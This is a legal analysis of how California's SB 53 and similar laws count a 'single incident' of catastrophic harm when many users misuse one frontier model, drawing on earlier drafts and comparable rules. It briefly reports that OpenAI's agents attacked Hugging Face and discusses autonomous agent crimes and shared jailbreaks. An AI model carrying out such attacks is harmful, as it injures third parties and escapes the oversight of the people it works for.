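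That company's release could still contribute to harm from the modified copy, since deployment includes making a model available for "modification". The definition only requires the incident to involve "a frontier model", which need not be identical to the one the developer released. The developer might argue that the modification, not the release, made the harm possible, but that argument concerns material contribution and would not change the number of incidents.

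Some descendants of a frontier model would fall outside SB 53's main definition of catastrophic risk. If someone trained a small new model on a frontier model's answers, using much less than 10²⁶ operations, the new model would not be a frontier model, so an incident involving only that model would not count. It could count under SB 53's second definition of catastrophic risk, which applies to the whistleblower protections in the Labor Code. That definition uses nearly the same words but refers to a "foundation model", which has no minimum computing requirement. Both definitions use the phrase "single incident" without explaining it.

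A developer's own updates cause more trouble for the release-as-cause reading. Releasing a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" requires a transparency report, just as releasing a new model does. Suppose 100 of the 200 users misuse the original model and the other 100 misuse a substantially modified version that the developer released six months later. Each group causes $800 million in damage. If each release creates its own incident, neither incident reaches the $1 billion threshold, although the total damage is $1.6 billion. A developer that updated its models often would have less harm to count for each release.

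Treating the two versions as the same model would avoid this result, and the phrase "version of an existing frontier model" partly supports this. But the shared model would then connect the losses, and the decision to release it would no longer matter much. A supporter could also rely on the original decision to develop the model, but this would combine even more harm and make it still harder to explain what "single" excludes.

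### Same model or same capability?

Attackers might use different models with the same dangerous capability. Suppose two models from one developer can both give expert-level help with chemical weapons, and unrelated groups seriously injure 30 people with help from each model, for a total of 60. If a shared capability could make separate attacks one incident, the developer would meet the threshold even though neither model's total would meet it alone.

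The act requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer assesses whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and its findings refer to advanced capabilities that may emerge in frontier models. These passages explain why a developer should look for dangerous capabilities, but they do not treat a capability as an incident. A capability poses a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to harm that meets the full definition, including the single-incident requirement.

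The words "one or more of its frontier models" slightly support combining the 30 injuries from each model. They allow an incident to involve two models, but they do not make two separate attacks one incident. The argument is even weaker if the models belong to different developers, because the definition starts with what "a frontier developer" does with a model.

The definition doesn't separate different capabilities of the same model either. Suppose unsupervised agents running on a model injure 30 people by attacking hospitals, and unrelated groups use the same model to injure another 30 with chemical weapons. Under the release-as-cause reading, all 60 injuries would count together, because the incident may involve a model doing "any" of the listed things. Combining only attacks that used the same capability would require adding that condition to the act.

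### How would a California court choose?

A California court would start with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context. People sometimes use "incident" for an event that lasts weeks and harms many victims, but they rarely use it for several unrelated crimes by people who don't know each other. If 200 burglars used the same brand of crowbar, we would not normally call the burglaries a single incident, even if the manufacturer should have foreseen them. This favours counting each attacker's misuse as a separate incident.

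Under section 1858 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, the court should also give effect to every part of the definition where possible, and it may not add words that the legislature left out. Giving effect to every part favours counting attacks separately, because "single" then has an obvious purpose and the developer's contribution remains distinct from the incident. The rule against adding words creates some difficulty for the per-attacker reading, which needs a test for when several people act together, such as a common plan, and the act does not contain one. It also creates difficulty for the release-as-cause reading, which needs a rule that a common source makes separate attacks one incident. Some other laws expressly link separate acts in this way, but SB 53 doesn't.

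Courts usually presume that a repeated term has the same meaning throughout an act. That presumption has limited value here because the act defines "critical safety incident" but not "single incident." It would still be hard to justify giving "single incident" one meaning in the main definition and another in the nearly identical definition for whistleblowers.

The best support for the release-as-cause reading is the act's instruction that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes." A court that found the wording evenly balanced could use this instruction to choose the reading that requires developers to disclose more. A developer would probably argue for a narrow reading, because failing to report an incident can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but the express instruction makes that argument harder to accept. Still, even a liberal interpretation must be a possible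 meaning of the words. The instruction can help a court decide how closely attackers must be connected to cause one incident, but it is a weaker reason to require no connection beyond their use of the same model.

A court may also consider the consequences of each reading. In *Park*, the Supreme Court of California rejected an interpretation partly because it would have "significant impacts the Legislature likely never intended". A developer would argue that treating the release as the cause has such an impact, since many small, unrelated thefts could eventually make almost any popular model a source of catastrophic risk. The state could answer that the harm must still be foreseeable, exceed $1 billion and come from one of a few listed kinds of conduct. If the text remained unclear, the court could look at earlier drafts of the law.

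Official practice might eventually influence the answer too, but there is little of it so far. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort information about AI incidents among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. The state concluded that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho reported, but that case did not involve unrelated attackers using the same released model.

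The wording fairly strongly favours the per-attacker reading over the release-as-cause reading. The best evidence is the word "single" and the separate roles of the deployment and the incident. The clauses on dates and multiple models add only a little. Because New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, the arguments from its structure should carry similar weight there.

The choice between the per-attacker and act-of-assistance readings is a closer call, since the definition mentions the model's conduct but not attackers. For cyberattacks and other unsupervised crimes, the two readings will usually give the same number of incidents. They differ most when one answer from the model helps many groups make weapons. Even then, the per-attacker reading is slightly stronger, because "incident involving" assistance more naturally describes an attack than a conversation, but a court could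 reasonably disagree.

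## What do the earlier drafts show?

A court that found "single incident" unclear could compare it with the wording of earlier bills. California's legislature passed one, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk changed between July and September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition very different from the one in its later amendment.

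The table applies each version to the 200 strangers who each use the same model to cause $8 million of damage, assuming the version covered what they did. SB 1047 required at least $500 million of damage, so the 63rd user would bring the total past its threshold, compared with the 126th under SB 53.

| Version | Words that decide which harms count together | Do the 200 losses add up? |
|---|---|---|
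| SB 1047, 8 April and 5 June 2024 | Cyberattacks: "a single incident or multiple related incidents". Other crimes by a model: no limit | Cyberattacks: only if "related". Other crimes: probably |
| SB 1047, committee text, 18 June 2024 | Cyberattacks: "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". Other crimes: no limit | Cyberattacks: only if "related". Other crimes: probably |
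| SB 1047 as passed, 28 and 29 August 2024 | Cyberattacks: "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". Other crimes: no limit | Cyberattacks: perhaps. Other crimes: probably |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Harm "caused or materially enabled by" a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model | Probably |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Doubtful |
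| SB 53, 5 September 2025 and as signed | "a single incident" | Probably not |
| New York amendment, March 2026, and Illinois act, July 2026 | "a single incident" | Probably not |

### SB 1047 and "related" incidents

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed four kinds of harm: mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from crimes that a model committed autonomously, and other threats of similar severity. Only the item on cyberattacks mentioned incidents. The 5 June version kept that wording.

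The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed adding mass casualties to the cyberattack item and rearranging its grammar, but kept the phrase "multiple related incidents". It described its smaller wording changes as clarifications and did not explain what would make two incidents related.

Attacks probably did not count as "related" just because they used the same model. The definition already covered only harms that a covered model caused or enabled, so "related" would have added nothing if a shared model made every attack related. On that view, 200 strangers who attacked different power companies in different ways would not have met the threshold. The argument for adding their losses together would have been stronger if the strangers had all exploited one software flaw that the model had found.

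The California Legislature amended the bill again on 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The version it passed no longer included the phrase "related incidents" and instead covered damage from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting, a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

This is close to the act-of-assistance reading, because providing instructions is an act by the model. If the model gave instructions to one user, who posted them online for the other 199, all the damage could have resulted from one act of help. If the model instructed each user separately, a court would have had to decide whether their attacks were a "series". That word usually suggests some connection between events, but it seems to require a weaker one than "related" does.

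The item on other crimes had no such limit. It covered at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. If the 200 users had each set an agent to steal $8 million, the item would not have required any link between the thefts. A developer could have argued that "an artificial intelligence model engaging in conduct" meant one episode of conduct, but that argument is much weaker than one based on the words "single incident".

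The weapons item also had no incident limit, but it probably would not have let a state add small attacks together. It referred to the creation or use of "a" weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". If twenty groups each used a chemical weapon to injure three people, no single weapon would have caused mass casualties.

SB 1047 is still useful for interpreting SB 53 because the two bills describe the developer's part in the harm in nearly the same way. The version of SB 1047 that passed in 2024 excluded harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. SB 53 refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" and adds the single-incident requirement, which most of SB 1047 lacked.

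That addition is good evidence against the release-as-cause reading. Wiener's earlier bill already linked the harm to the model's release, and it mostly allowed separate harms to be counted together. If the release were the "single incident", the new words would have changed very little.

However, a different session of the legislature passed SB 1047, and it never became law. It would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, whereas SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. SB 53's drafters may have written a new definition for a new kind of law without intending every difference from the old one as a correction.

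### Could small frauds add up to $500 million?

In 2024, people argued over whether many small frauds or deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos) could together reach SB 1047's $500 million threshold. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised critical harm as mass casualties or $500 million in damages "from related incidents". By that summary, damages from unrelated frauds could not be combined to reach the threshold.

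But in the April and June versions, "related incidents" applied only to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The guide also mentions a $10 million limit for fine-tuning, which Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists among the August changes. The guide may therefore describe a version that no longer contained the words "related incidents".

The text of SB 1047 gave some basis for the worry about fraud by AI agents. If agents running on one model, with little human supervision, committed 100,000 frauds that cost their victims an average of $5,000, the total would be exactly $500 million. That would have been enough, because the bill required "at least" that amount and did not require the frauds to have a common organiser.

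Deepfakes would have been harder to include. The item on crimes by a model required death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, so a fake video that only humiliated someone would not have counted toward the total. A fake video that tricked a company into paying might have counted. But if a person planned the fraud and used the model only to make the video, the developer could have argued that the model had not acted with limited supervision.

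The bill offered a possible answer to that argument. Its list included conduct that would be aiding and abetting a crime if a human did it, so the bill might have covered a model that helped a fraudster without close supervision, even though the fraudster took the money. Aiding and abetting usually requires the helper to know about the crime and intend to help, and it is unclear how a court would have applied that requirement to a model. SB 53 has no similar wording for fraud.

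Supporters of the bill emphasised causation rather than the number of incidents. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, wrote that the August amendments would hold a developer liable only if its model "materially enabled" the malicious actor. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

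The April version had a similar test, which counted only harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Assembly committee replaced this test in June because it could exclude too much. The committee gave the example of a robot that went on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have covered the attack because the person behind the robot could have used a knife instead.

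Tests like these would have excluded many ordinary scams, since a criminal can write a convincing email without a frontier model. But the losses from the remaining scams could still have been added together. If a model made all 100,000 frauds possible, the total would have been $500 million.

SB 53 has a single-incident requirement, which deals with this problem much more directly. Wiener may have added it in response to the 2024 argument, but that is a guess, since the official synopses of SB 53 don't connect the two.

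### What did the July version of SB 53 cover?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, gives the bill's definition of catastrophic risk as it stood on 8 July. It covered a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability". A dangerous capability meant a model's capacity to do any of several listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

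It isn't clear that this would have covered the 200 strangers. They had no "scheme", because they never made a plan together. "Course of conduct" is a better fit, but the definition did not specify whose conduct it meant.

If it meant the attackers' conduct, the 200 strangers would probably have had 200 courses of conduct, but if it meant the developer's, all the losses might have counted together. A developer that kept selling access to its model for a year while reports of theft came in could easily be said to have followed one course of conduct. The sentence began with the developer's acts, which gives the second reading some support.

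The phrase could also have meant the model's conduct. The July list included a model's capacity to "engage in conduct" that would be a crime if a human did it, so 200 agents running on the same model might have been part of one course of conduct by that model. But "single" probably applied to all three nouns, and a single course of conduct normally has a continuing purpose, which agents used by strangers for unrelated thefts would not have had.

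The July wording most clearly affected people who worked together. Suppose the 200 users were members of one gang that had agreed to rob 200 companies. Under that wording, their thefts would have been one scheme, with $1.6 billion of damage. Under the September version, a developer could argue that the gang caused 200 incidents, because the legislature had removed the words that would have joined the thefts.

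The deletion of "scheme" creates a problem for the per-attacker reading, which allows people with a common plan to cause one incident together. The deletion may mean that separate attacks no longer count together even when they are part of one plan. Each attack would then have to reach the threshold alone, which is a narrower rule than the per-attacker reading. The best reply is that "incident" can include a closely connected operation even without the word "scheme".

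The September version also replaced "involving a dangerous capability" with "involving a frontier model doing any of the following". The July wording gave some support to counting all misuse of one capability as a single incident, because a capability exists whether or not anyone uses it. The later wording requires the model to do something, so a shared capability is a weaker reason to combine separate attacks.

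The list also became shorter. In July it included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so it covered attacks in which a person directed the model. The final list covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision.

This could matter as much as the number of incidents. If all 200 users carried out cyberattacks but 120 of them directed the model step by step, the July list would have covered all $1.6 billion of damage, instead of only the $640 million that the other 80 caused.

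### Why did "scheme, or course of conduct" disappear?

In a new analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The main changes included dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

One entry in the list is "Narrowing and refining various definitions", and its only example is the folding of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" does not appear in the list. Its deletion could be one of the other changes to definitions, but the entry does not show whether the drafters meant to narrow the definition or just tidy it up.

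Merging one definition into the other does not explain the deletion either, because the drafters could have written "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a frontier model doing any of the following". That wording makes sense and would have kept the old counting rule. Someone seems to have decided that the extra words should be removed, or at least that the bill did not need them.

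The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for senators before their final vote, describes catastrophic risks as "events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The word "events" is weak evidence that the harm should come from one event rather than from everything people do with a model, because the phrase is a short paraphrase in brackets and the document contains outdated material. It still says developers would report incidents to the attorney general, although the September amendments had given that role to the Office of Emergency Services.

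The opponents' earlier complaints suggest a possible motive for this deletion. In 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that SB 1047 could make developers liable for uses they did not control, arguing that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm". The Chamber also opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, and would presumably have welcomed a change that made separate misuses harder to add together. But its 2024 complaint concerned the duty to be able to shut down a model, and the committee's list does not connect the Chamber with the deletion.

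One change to the definition, however, made the threshold easier to reach by lowering the required number of deaths or serious injuries from more than 100 to more than 50. We therefore can't assume that every change between July and September helped developers. The lower number may have been a concession in exchange for stricter counting, but that is speculation.

### Does deleting the words mean rejecting the idea?

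When a legislature removes words from a bill, courts often treat that as evidence that the final law should not have the effect of those words. On that approach, a court should not read "scheme, or course of conduct" back into SB 53. A developer would add that if the legislature decided not to combine the acts of people who work together, it is unlikely to have wanted to combine the acts of strangers.

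The inference could be wrong, because a drafter might have deleted the words on the view that "single incident" already seemed to include schemes. The committee's reference to "refining" definitions is consistent with that. If so, the deletion did not change the law, and the July version would show what the drafters thought an incident could include.

Neither house held a floor vote on the July version, so it is also a stretch to say that the legislature rejected its wording. The Senate first voted on the bill on 28 May, before the July text existed, and the Assembly voted on 12 September, a week after the shorter definition appeared. The September committee analysis warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Many legislators may never have noticed the change in wording.

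The July version may not have covered unrelated actors, in which case the deletion cannot have removed them. But this gives little support to the reading that treats the release as the cause, because the 200 strangers would then have been outside even the broader version of the definition.

The drafters presumably included "scheme" and "course of conduct" in July because they thought a single incident could be smaller than a scheme. If "single incident" had included all misuse of a released model from the beginning, as supporters of that reading would have to argue, those terms would have added almost nothing, because any scheme that used the model would already have been part of the incident created by its release.

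The July text is therefore evidence against the release-as-cause reading whatever the reason for the deletion, and that evidence is somewhat stronger if the deletion was a deliberate narrowing. It helps much less in choosing between the other two readings, because neither "scheme" nor "course of conduct" shows whether the drafters were counting attacks or acts of assistance.

### The change in New York

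New York's change was larger than California's. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 counted harm "caused or materially enabled by" a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model. Like most of SB 1047, this wording tied the harm to the developer's act and did not mention incidents. The 200 strangers' losses would probably have been added together if the release materially enabled each one.

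The March 2026 amendment replaced this with California's definition. A developer in New York could argue that the legislature had a test based on release and gave it up for one based on a single incident. It would be strange to read the new words as restoring the old test, especially since the legislature could have kept it by leaving the definition alone.

The likely reason for the change weakens this argument. Legislators who wanted companies to have similar duties in both states would have copied "single incident" along with the rest of California's definition, even if they had never thought about repeated misuse. The same is true of Illinois.

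Courts in New York and Illinois could use the California drafts to interpret words that their own legislatures borrowed. But they would have less reason to draw conclusions from the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct", because California's legislators made that change. In New York, the state's own move away from a definition based on release is better evidence.

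## How do other laws and AI incident registers link separate acts?

Many lawmakers in other fields have written rules for when several harmful events count as one. Depending on the law, events may count together because they exploited the same vulnerability, had the same root cause or came from the same origin. These rules don't bind a court interpreting SB 53, but they show which words lawmakers use to combine separate events. We can test whether those words would combine the acts of 200 strangers who share only a model.

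### Attacks through the same vulnerability

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, broadly those that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important. Under the SEC (2023) rule, an incident can be one unauthorised occurrence or "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". A company may therefore have to disclose several small break-ins together, even if none would be material alone.

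The SEC gave two examples. In one, the same attacker makes many small attacks, related in time and form, on a company. The other is "a series of related attacks from multiple actors exploiting the same vulnerability". The second example is the closest precedent for combining the acts of attackers who don't know each other, because it doesn't require a common plan.

The example is ambiguous, though. Exploiting the same vulnerability might be enough to make the attacks related, or they might also need another connection, such as happening close together. The SEC left "related" undefined, although one commenter had suggested defining related incidents as those "performed by the same malicious actor or that exploited the same vulnerability", which would have resolved the ambiguity.

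The SEC had originally proposed a broader rule that would have required companies to disclose a series of incidents that were immaterial individually but had become material in total. Many commenters objected that companies experience too many small events to track them all. Others wanted guidance on which incidents to combine and over what period, and suggested one year or two. The SEC dropped the proposal, partly because companies might have needed extensive systems to monitor every immaterial event. Instead, it added the words about a related series to its definition of an incident.

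The release-as-cause reading of SB 53 would raise a similar difficulty. If every listed misuse of a model counted towards one total, a developer would have to track small harms for years in case the total passed the threshold.

The SEC's rule also combines only the effects on one company. If 200 attackers used the same software flaw to take $8 million from each of 200 companies, each company would consider whether its own loss was material, and nobody would add the losses up to $1.6 billion. The SEC said that the same incident could be reportable for some companies but not for others.

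A listed AI developer that runs its model on its own servers could itself have to disclose repeated jailbreaks, since they might be related unauthorised occurrences on its systems. But it is debatable whether a jailbreak jeopardises the "integrity" of those systems, as the definition would require. Even if it does, the developer would have to assess the effect on its own business, which could be small even if the attackers' victims lost a lot.

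The rule may not last, since five trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind the disclosure requirements or narrow them significantly (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*).

### Repeated incidents with the same root cause

European cybersecurity law has a more precise rule. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024), a regulation for providers of digital infrastructure, treats several minor incidents as one significant incident if they meet three conditions:

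- they have occurred at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together, they meet the regulation's test for financial loss.

Another copy of the regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* (2024), includes that test. The incident must have caused, or be able to cause, a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. For example, a company with a turnover of €20 million might have three break-ins in five months, each costing €200,000. If they all have the same apparent root cause, they count as one incident with a loss of €600,000, which is above the €500,000 threshold. If each has a different cause, none of them meets the loss test.

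The European Commission's *Article 8 Major incidents* applies almost the same rule to financial companies. Both regulations call the smaller events "incidents" before treating them as one. This suggests that a shared cause does not automatically make several incidents one, because otherwise the regulations would hardly need a special rule. SB 53 has no such rule.

The term "root cause" would also fit a model's release awkwardly. A developer investigating 200 misuses would normally look for the safeguard that failed. If 200 users had each found a different way around the safeguards, the developer could say that the release caused all the misuses, but this would not help it fix anything.

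### Occurrences with the same origin

Laws on nuclear accidents and oil spills have the wording that best suits the release-as-cause reading. The 1963 Vienna Convention on liability for nuclear damage, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines a nuclear incident as "any occurrence or series of occurrences having the same origin which causes nuclear damage". The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention* (2023), a parallel treaty for a different group of countries, has the same definition. The later *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (UK government, 2025) also covers a grave and imminent threat of damage, but only for preventive measures.

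The US Oil Pollution Act's definition of an incident in the U.S. Code also uses the phrase "having the same origin". It covers one occurrence, or a series of occurrences with the same origin, that results in a discharge of oil or a substantial threat of one. The series can involve more than one vessel or facility, so accidents to several ships can be one incident if they have the same origin.

If SB 53 contained these words, California could argue that all 200 losses originated in one decision to release a model. It wouldn't have to show that the users exploited the same weakness or acted within a particular period.

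The state would still have to explain why the origin was the model's release and not something later. If a tanker runs aground and leaks oil on three days, the grounding is the obvious origin of all three leaks. But suppose a shipyard sells twenty tankers with the same weak valve, and the valves fail in different places over ten years. The valve's design is a common origin in one sense, but most people would say there had been twenty spills.

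Releasing a model is more like selling tankers than running one aground. In the 200-user case, each loss also follows a user's decision to commit a crime, and it would be natural to say that a theft originates with the thief. Courts have dealt with such decisions in insurance and tort cases, but the phrase "same origin" does not determine how far back they should look for the origin.

Nuclear and oil-pollution laws also generally limit how much a company has to pay for each incident. Combining several occurrences into one incident can therefore help the company, because only one limit applies. Under SB 53, combining them would hurt the developer by making the threshold easier to reach. Even a court decision that interpreted "same origin" broadly would therefore need to be applied to SB 53 with care, because the company it helped might have wanted the opposite result under SB 53.

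### Separate incidents in one report

The relationship in the European Union's medical-device rules is closer to the one in SB 53, because a manufacturer must report harm connected with a product that many other people use. Article 87(9) of the medical-device regulation lets the manufacturer send periodic summaries of "similar serious incidents" involving the same device or device type instead of reporting each one. The manufacturer must have identified the root cause or taken corrective action, or the incidents must be common and well documented. The authorities must also agree to the arrangement.

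The incidents remain separate even when their reports are combined. Article 89(9) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) also uses the plural, requiring national authorities to coordinate in some cases if there is concern about a "cluster of serious incidents" with one manufacturer's device. If a single factory mistake caused one model of pump to injure fifty patients, the cluster would contain fifty incidents.

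Article 88 of the EU regulation treats less serious incidents differently. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of these incidents if it could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The increase itself triggers the report, so nobody has to decide whether the incidents count as one. A similar rule could cover many small thefts committed with the same AI model, but SB 53 does not have one.

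The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer generally has to report a serious incident even if it harmed only one patient, so treating fifty injuries as separate incidents doesn't exempt them from reporting. Under SB 53, separating the 200 losses could mean that the developer reports nothing. A lawmaker could therefore accept separate incidents in a device law but not in a law with a high threshold.

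### Variants in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. People have to index and classify each entry, which created a practical problem for its editors when systems repeatedly caused the same kind of harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed recording such repetitions as "variants" of an incident already in the database.

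Under one definition, a variant is an incident that has the same causes and involves the same AI systems as a known incident, and produces similar harms. The main example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If a system repeatedly misidentified Palestinians, each later case would be a variant of the first, because the system, its goals, its technical failings, the harm and the affected population would all be the same.

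They also applied the idea to models that generate text or images, which they said could produce thousands of unreported incidents. The editors could group these under the first incident with similar causes and harms. That seems to include at least some cases where unconnected people use the same model.

It is less clear whether all the losses in the 200-user case would qualify. The users share a model and cause similar harm, but the "causative factors" could mean either the model's tendency to help or the method each person used. If the methods differed, the editors could reasonably disagree about whether the thefts were variants.

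Even if the 200 thefts were variants, the database would not have merged them. If the first theft were incident 2000, later ones could be numbered 2000.1, 2000.2 and so on under the proposed system. There would be one main entry for all 200 thefts, but the definition calls each variant "an incident". McGregor and colleagues introduced the category to save editors work, not to add up losses for comparison with a legal threshold. The single main entry would therefore not be evidence that only one incident had occurred.

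### Does the EU AI Act need a single event?

The EU AI Act uses two terms that resemble those in SB 53. One is "serious incident", which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including a person's death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. One death is enough, so there is much less need to combine separate harms than under SB 53.

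The AI Act's definition of "serious incident" does not include the word "single". As Sidhu and colleagues noted, the act doesn't define "incident" on its own. But the European Commission says reporting under the act should follow the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) where possible, and the OECD's definition of an AI incident covers "an event, circumstance or series of events". A serious incident could therefore probably include more than one event, though neither definition specifies how closely the events must be connected.

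Some examples in the draft come fairly close to the release-as-cause reading. The Commission says that only large-scale infringements of fundamental rights should be reportable. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Such a system may make thousands of decisions about different people, but the Commission treats these decisions, which are connected by the system that made them, as one infringement.

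However, the recruitment system repeats the same fault in ordinary use, whereas the 200 users each choose to commit a crime. The Commission would also limit reportable harm to harm from intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. The draft covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, and expressly excludes the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

The AI Act's definition of a "widespread infringement" expressly combines harm across countries. One part of the definition covers harm in at least three member states that has common features and happens at the same time, provided the same operator committed the infringement. Strangers who misused the same model would not meet that last condition through their own acts, however similar.

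The Commission also compared how other EU laws use the words "event" and "incident". It concluded that "event" seems to mean the bare occurrence, while "incident" means its concrete result. On that usage, an attack that harms someone fits "incident" better than the model's release that made it possible. The comparison appears in a footnote to draft guidance on a different law, so it would have very little weight in California.

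Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have their own duty to report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, explains that a developer following the EU's voluntary code of practice can group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. The deadline for a death is ten days, so a developer that learned of one death on 1 March and a similar one on 8 March could report both together by 11 March.

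The reports must include a root cause analysis, with any safeguards that users got around, and any connected patterns the developer has found. If 200 people used the same jailbreak, the developer could describe it once and list all the harm. As with medical devices, though, reporting incidents together does not make them one incident.

The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on matters such as public health, safety or society as a whole. The definition does not mention incidents or set a minimum number of deaths. A risk that thousands of unconnected people will misuse a model could therefore be systemic without anyone having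 to decide how many incidents they would cause.

### A ladder of connection between attackers

The 200 users in the original example have no connection except the model, but real attackers may have something else in common. We can arrange the possibilities on a ladder, assuming that each user still causes $8 million of damage through conduct on SB 53's list:

- **No link:** each user finds a different way around the model's safeguards.
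- **Same weakness:** the users independently discover the same weakness in the safeguards.
- **Shared jailbreak:** one user publishes a jailbreak, and the other 199 copy it.
- **One seller:** all the users buy the same attack tool, which runs on the model.
- **One group:** the users belong to a gang and carry out a common plan.

The table applies each rule's test of connection to these cases. It leaves out other limits, such as the SEC's focus on one company and the nuclear treaties' restriction to nuclear damage. All the answers are inferences from the rules' wording, because the rules were not written for these cases.

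| Rule | No link | Same weakness | Shared jailbreak | One seller | One group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC: "related" occurrences | Separate | Probably one | Probably one | Probably one | Probably one |
| EU cybersecurity: same apparent root cause | Probably separate | Probably one | Probably one | Probably one | One if they used the same weakness |
| Nuclear and oil: "same origin" | One only if the release is the origin | Doubtful, unless the release is the origin | Perhaps one | Perhaps one | Probably one |
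| EU medical devices | Separate, perhaps in one report | Separate, perhaps in one report | Separate, perhaps in one report | Separate, perhaps in one report | Separate, perhaps in one report |
| AI Incident Database | Perhaps variants | Probably variants | Probably variants | Probably variants | Variants or one incident |
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Probably separate | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably one |

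Moving up the ladder doesn't always make it easier to combine the attacks. A gang that used a different technique against each of its 200 victims would have a common plan, but its attacks might not share a root cause. If strangers independently found the same weakness, their attacks would share a root cause but not a plan. A rule based on how the attacks worked can therefore give the opposite answer to a rule based on who was behind them.

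The rule also determines how much it matters whether the attackers discovered the jailbreak independently or used a published one. It hardly matters under a rule that links attacks exploiting the same vulnerability. It matters more under a "same origin" rule, because the other 199 attacks followed from the jailbreak's publication. If the attackers discovered it independently, the nearest common origin is the safeguard's design or the model's release.

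The seller's case is the least certain. Someone who sells a tool and has no further contact with the buyers is much like someone who publishes a jailbreak. A seller who chooses the targets and takes a share of the proceeds is running something more like a gang, as in the loosely organised ShinyHunters operation. If the seller keeps updating the tool to exploit new weaknesses, the attacks still share a supplier but may no longer share a root cause.

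Counting by weakness also has the odd result that a developer's quick fix, while preventing some harm, can split the rest into incidents too small to reach SB 53's threshold. Suppose 120 of the 200 users exploit one jailbreak and cause $960 million of damage before the developer fixes it. The other 80 then use a different jailbreak and cause $640 million. If each jailbreak creates its own incident, neither reaches the threshold, although the total is $1.6 billion.

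None of the three readings of SB 53 matches the middle of the ladder well. The release-as-cause reading combines all the attacks in every case. The per-attacker reading combines them only in the gang's case, and perhaps when a seller directs the buyers. The act-of-assistance reading would usually treat users of a published jailbreak separately. But the SEC and EU cybersecurity rules would probably combine attacks that exploit a shared weakness, even if the attackers were strangers.

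### What do these rules prove about SB 53?

A developer would argue that lawmakers use words such as "series", "related" or "same origin" when they want to combine separate events, and that California's legislature chose not to use them in SB 53. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but the wording of SB 1047, by the same senator, is better evidence of what the legislature intended, because there is no sign that anyone drafting SB 53 considered the definition of an oil spill.

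Express words linking separate acts in another law also do not prove that "incident" would have a narrower meaning without them. Drafters sometimes define a word to extend its ordinary meaning and sometimes just to avoid an argument. The SEC said that "cybersecurity incident" should be interpreted broadly, and it still added the words about a related series.

According to the European Commission (2025), an incident at an EU financial company can be "a single event or a series of linked events". This creates a more specific problem for developers, because it implies that a *single* incident can be a series. If SB 53 were read the same way, "single" would stop the state from adding two incidents together but would not limit the number of attacks that one incident could include. The court would still need to decide what link the attacks needed.

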